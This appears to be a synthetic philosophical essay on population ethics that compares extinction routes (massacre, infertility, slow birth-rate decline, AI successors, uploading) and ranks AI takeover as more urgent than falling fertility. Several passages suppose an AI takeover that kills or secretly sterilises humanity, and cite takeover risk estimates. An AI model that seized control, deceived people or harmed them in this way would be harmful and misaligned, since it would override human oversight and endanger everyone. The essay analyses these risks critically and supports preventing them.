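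Roberts agrees that possible people matter, but denies that all their losses do. On her proposal, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering counts because the child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child's loss doesn't count because the child never exists in the world where it misses out. Every loss in the massacre falls on someone who exists in that outcome, so it counts, but the unlived lives after the pill would have belonged to people who never exist in that outcome, so their losses don't. This explains why someone could condemn the massacre and accept the pill without treating future people as unimportant.

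This answer to McMahan is coherent, but it has an implication that is hard to accept. Suppose the pill raised each living person's well-being only from 9.99 to 10. That tiny benefit would still seem to justify ending humanity, because no one in that world would have a loss that counted. Most people who could accept childlessness for a good reason would not think this reason good enough.

### What could change the total view's answer

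The losses from massacre and infertility are nearly equal only if humanity would otherwise have a very long future. If other dangers gave humanity a 20% chance of ending each century, it would survive about four more centuries on average. With 8.2 billion people alive at a time, that is about 3.3 trillion years of future life. The 370 billion years that a massacre takes from the living would then be about a tenth of the total loss, instead of less than a millionth. The 20 billion extra lives in a slow decline would also matter much more.

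The future might also be bad. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, but some people doubt this. Mogensen quotes Paul Taylor, who thought that the community of living things would most likely greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!", and Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because humans torment so many animals.

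If the future contained more suffering than happiness, the total view would favour extinction even by killing, because the harm of the killing would again be small compared with the suffering it prevented. Nearly all pro-extinction theorists reject killing, but they need something besides the total view to do so, such as a right not to be killed. This is a serious objection to using the total view alone, even for people who are optimistic about the future.

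Successors raise a similar problem. Let v be the value of the successors' future, counting the human one as 1. The total loss in a massacre is then

(1 − v) × 10¹⁸ + 370 billion,

measured in years of good human life. If the AI's future is worthless, v is 0 and nearly everything is lost. On Christiano's guess that an unaligned AI might recover a quarter of the value, v is 0.25. If v is exactly 1, the only loss is the 370 billion years, and the total view agrees with Narveson about how bad the massacre is. But if the AI's future were better than ours by more than about 0.00004%, the total view would count the massacre as an improvement.

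On the total view, infertility could even be worse than the massacre. An AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, whereas an infertile humanity without advanced machines would leave nothing behind. If the AI's future had 1% of the value of ours, the massacre would lose 99% of the future's value and infertility would lose all of it.

The numbers are even more lopsided for emulations. Bostrom estimates that computers spread across the reachable universe could run at least 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience. A billion years of biological life on Earth is almost nothing by comparison. Someone who accepts the estimate and thinks emulations are conscious would worry much less about the end of *Homo sapiens* than about losing the chance to create digital minds. Universal uploading could then be one of the best things ever to happen, even if nobody survived the scan. Anyone who won't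 accept that conclusion has a reason to give special weight to people who already exist.

Slow decline can also be far better than sudden infertility because people may reverse it. Geruso and Spears point out that the 90% chance that fertility will still be below replacement in 2300 leaves a 10% chance that it will have recovered by then. The population would still be in the billions then, so a later recovery would also save almost all of the future. If there is a 95% chance that some group starts growing again before the end, the expected loss is a twentieth of the loss from universal infertility. On the total view, the chance of recovery matters far more than the 20 billion lives lived before the end.

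### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Beckstead writes in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future. Few people can be certain which view is right, so a careful person might give the total view a 30% chance and Narveson's view 70%.

Most of the theories imply that the massacre would be wrong. Narveson, Finneron-Burns, Frick and Benatar all condemn it, as does a total theorist who expects a good future. The exceptions are people who count only total well-being and think either that the future would be bad or that the AI would make better use of it than humans would.

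The theorists disagree about chosen decline. Total theorists and Frick would regret it, Narveson wouldn't, and Benatar would be pleased. What someone unsure which theory is right should conclude depends on how they compare the theories, as two simple methods show.

One method is to multiply the stakes under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is right. If someone gives the total view only a 1% chance, a chosen decline that ended humanity would still have an expected loss of 1% of 10¹⁸ years of life, about 27,000 times the years the living would lose in a massacre. The theory with the largest stakes therefore determines the answer even if the person hardly believes it. But a small probability that the future will be terrible creates equally large stakes in favor of extinction, so the answer would depend on which of two remote possibilities seemed slightly more likely.

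The other method puts both theories on the same scale, with the massacre scoring 100 on each. Chosen extinction scores nearly 100 on the total view and 0 on Narveson's, so for the person with 30% confidence in the total view it scores about 30. This is closer to the view many people seem to hold, that chosen extinction would be sad but not remotely comparable to mass murder. However, the only justification for the common scale is the wish to stop one theory from dominating.

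Both methods favour keeping the choice open. If humanity continues for a few more centuries and then concludes that Benatar was right, people can still stop having children, though by then more people will have lived lives that he thinks should never have started. If humanity ends and Benatar was wrong, nobody can correct the mistake. This is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps such as sterilisation or scanning the last human bodies, and a weaker reason to worry about a birth rate of 1.5, because people can still raise it.

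### Which danger to work on first

On the timescales now under discussion, preventing an AI takeover is much more urgent than raising birth rates. Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk in the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

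At 1.5 children per woman, by contrast, the population would take nearly 1,300 years to fall to 5,000. Geruso's *Depopulation and longtermism* (2025) argues that a future in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves is at least as likely as any other. Even if that is right, waiting ten years to start work on it would do little harm, whereas the period Christiano was warning about is less than a third as long.

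People can agree with this order without caring about distant generations. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest AI risks. If one takeover in ten would kill everyone, a 10% chance of takeover next year would mean a 1% chance of a massacre, or 82 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die in a normal year. On Narveson's view, this would be an emergency even without counting unborn people.

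A threat can be urgent without being violent. An AI that secretly sterilised everyone would kill nobody, but people might have only a few decades to find a cure. A rushed programme of destructive uploading could be just as hard to undo. An AI takeover could lead to a massacre or sterilisation, or leave humanity poor and slowly dwindling, so preventing one would protect people against several endings. It would also help them reverse a slow decline later, because they would still control the land and money they needed to raise families.

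AI safety work would not stop people who were in full control from choosing not to have children, but it hardly competes with research on birth rates for people or money. A demographer who studies why families have become smaller usually could not have made AI safer instead, and good records of birth rates are cheap. A government that had to choose between spending a large sum on AI safety or on encouraging births should choose AI safety.

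### Should forecasts report the routes separately?

A single percentage for "existential risk from AI" hides the differences that matter most to many people. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk at 10%. Anna expects a 9% chance of a massacre and a 1% chance that people choose childlessness until nobody is left, while Ben expects the reverse. To a total theorist who expects a good future and no valuable successors, the two forecasts are almost equally alarming. On Narveson's view, the expected loss is 33 billion years of life under Anna's forecast and less than 4 billion under Ben's.

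The institute's agenda lists extinction, disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship as separate catastrophes, but its extinction category could still include both a massacre and a contented end to births. Christiano instead separated takeover from the deaths it might involve. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them, and he said it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the change or soon afterwards. His 10% figure was therefore not a forecast of extinction.

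Forecasters could follow his example by giving one probability for a takeover and another for everyone dying if it happened. They could then estimate the chance that people lose the ability to have children, and the chance that fertility stays below replacement by choice until some distant date. They should also say whether emulations or AI systems would count as survivors, as both could under Bostrom's definition of humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth.

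Forecasters can count a route to extinction without calling it bad. In 2002 Bostrom would have counted a collective end to reproduction only if it was bad, but in a 2013 paper he counted extinction before humanity reaches its technological potential as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be relatively benign on some theories. The later approach suits forecasters better because they can estimate how likely an ending is and leave readers to judge whether it is bad.

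Splitting the probability of extinction into separate endings could make extinction look more likely without any new evidence, because people tend to give a higher total probability when an event is divided into parts. Forecasters could limit this problem by checking that their parts add up to the total they would have given anyway. Nobody has a good record of predicting births centuries ahead, so for the slow routes a wide range such as "0.1% to 10% by the year 3000" would be more honest than a precise figure, and more useful than leaving those routes out.

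### What people who don't want children owe the future

If unborn people matter as much as the total view implies, a couple who could raise a happy child seem to have a strong reason to do so. Very few people think the couple has a duty to. Pregnancy and parenthood place heavy demands on someone's body and take years of their life, and we don't usually require sacrifices that large, even to save people who already exist. For example, nobody has to donate a kidney to a stranger.

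In practice the future doesn't depend on the people who least want children. If a fifth of women had none, the others would need an average of 2.6 to keep the population steady. That is high by current standards, but some people want three or four children and can't afford them. Helping them would benefit living parents and future generations. Life and Letters (2025), a magazine of the University of Texas, notes that Geruso and Spears's book doesn't demand huge families.

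Compulsion would also be a poor way to protect the future. Geruso and Spears write that governments that forced people to have children, or not to have them, typically wrecked lives, and that it is far from clear whether these policies changed fertility much. A coercive policy could therefore harm living people with no assurance of a benefit centuries later.

Narveson came to a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he accepts that happy lives are good and that this is a reason to have children, but says that others may compel people only to prevent harm to actual persons. In 1967 he had suggested that there might be a duty to have children if a society would suffer without population growth. That might seem to apply to a country with too few young people to nurse the old. If machines could do the nursing, even that argument for compulsion would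 no longer apply.

The hardest case would come if only 5,000 people were left, most of them didn't want children, and no machine could carry a pregnancy. Roberts worries that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, it may be worse even than survival that makes life much worse for the people who exist. A total theorist who expected 10¹⁶ good lives to follow would find it very hard to explain why those people should be free to refuse to have children. Someone who believes in a right to refuse could answer that forcing a woman to bear a child would be wrong even though the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. The 5,000 could still ask for volunteers, and would have good reason to make parenthood as easy as possible for them.
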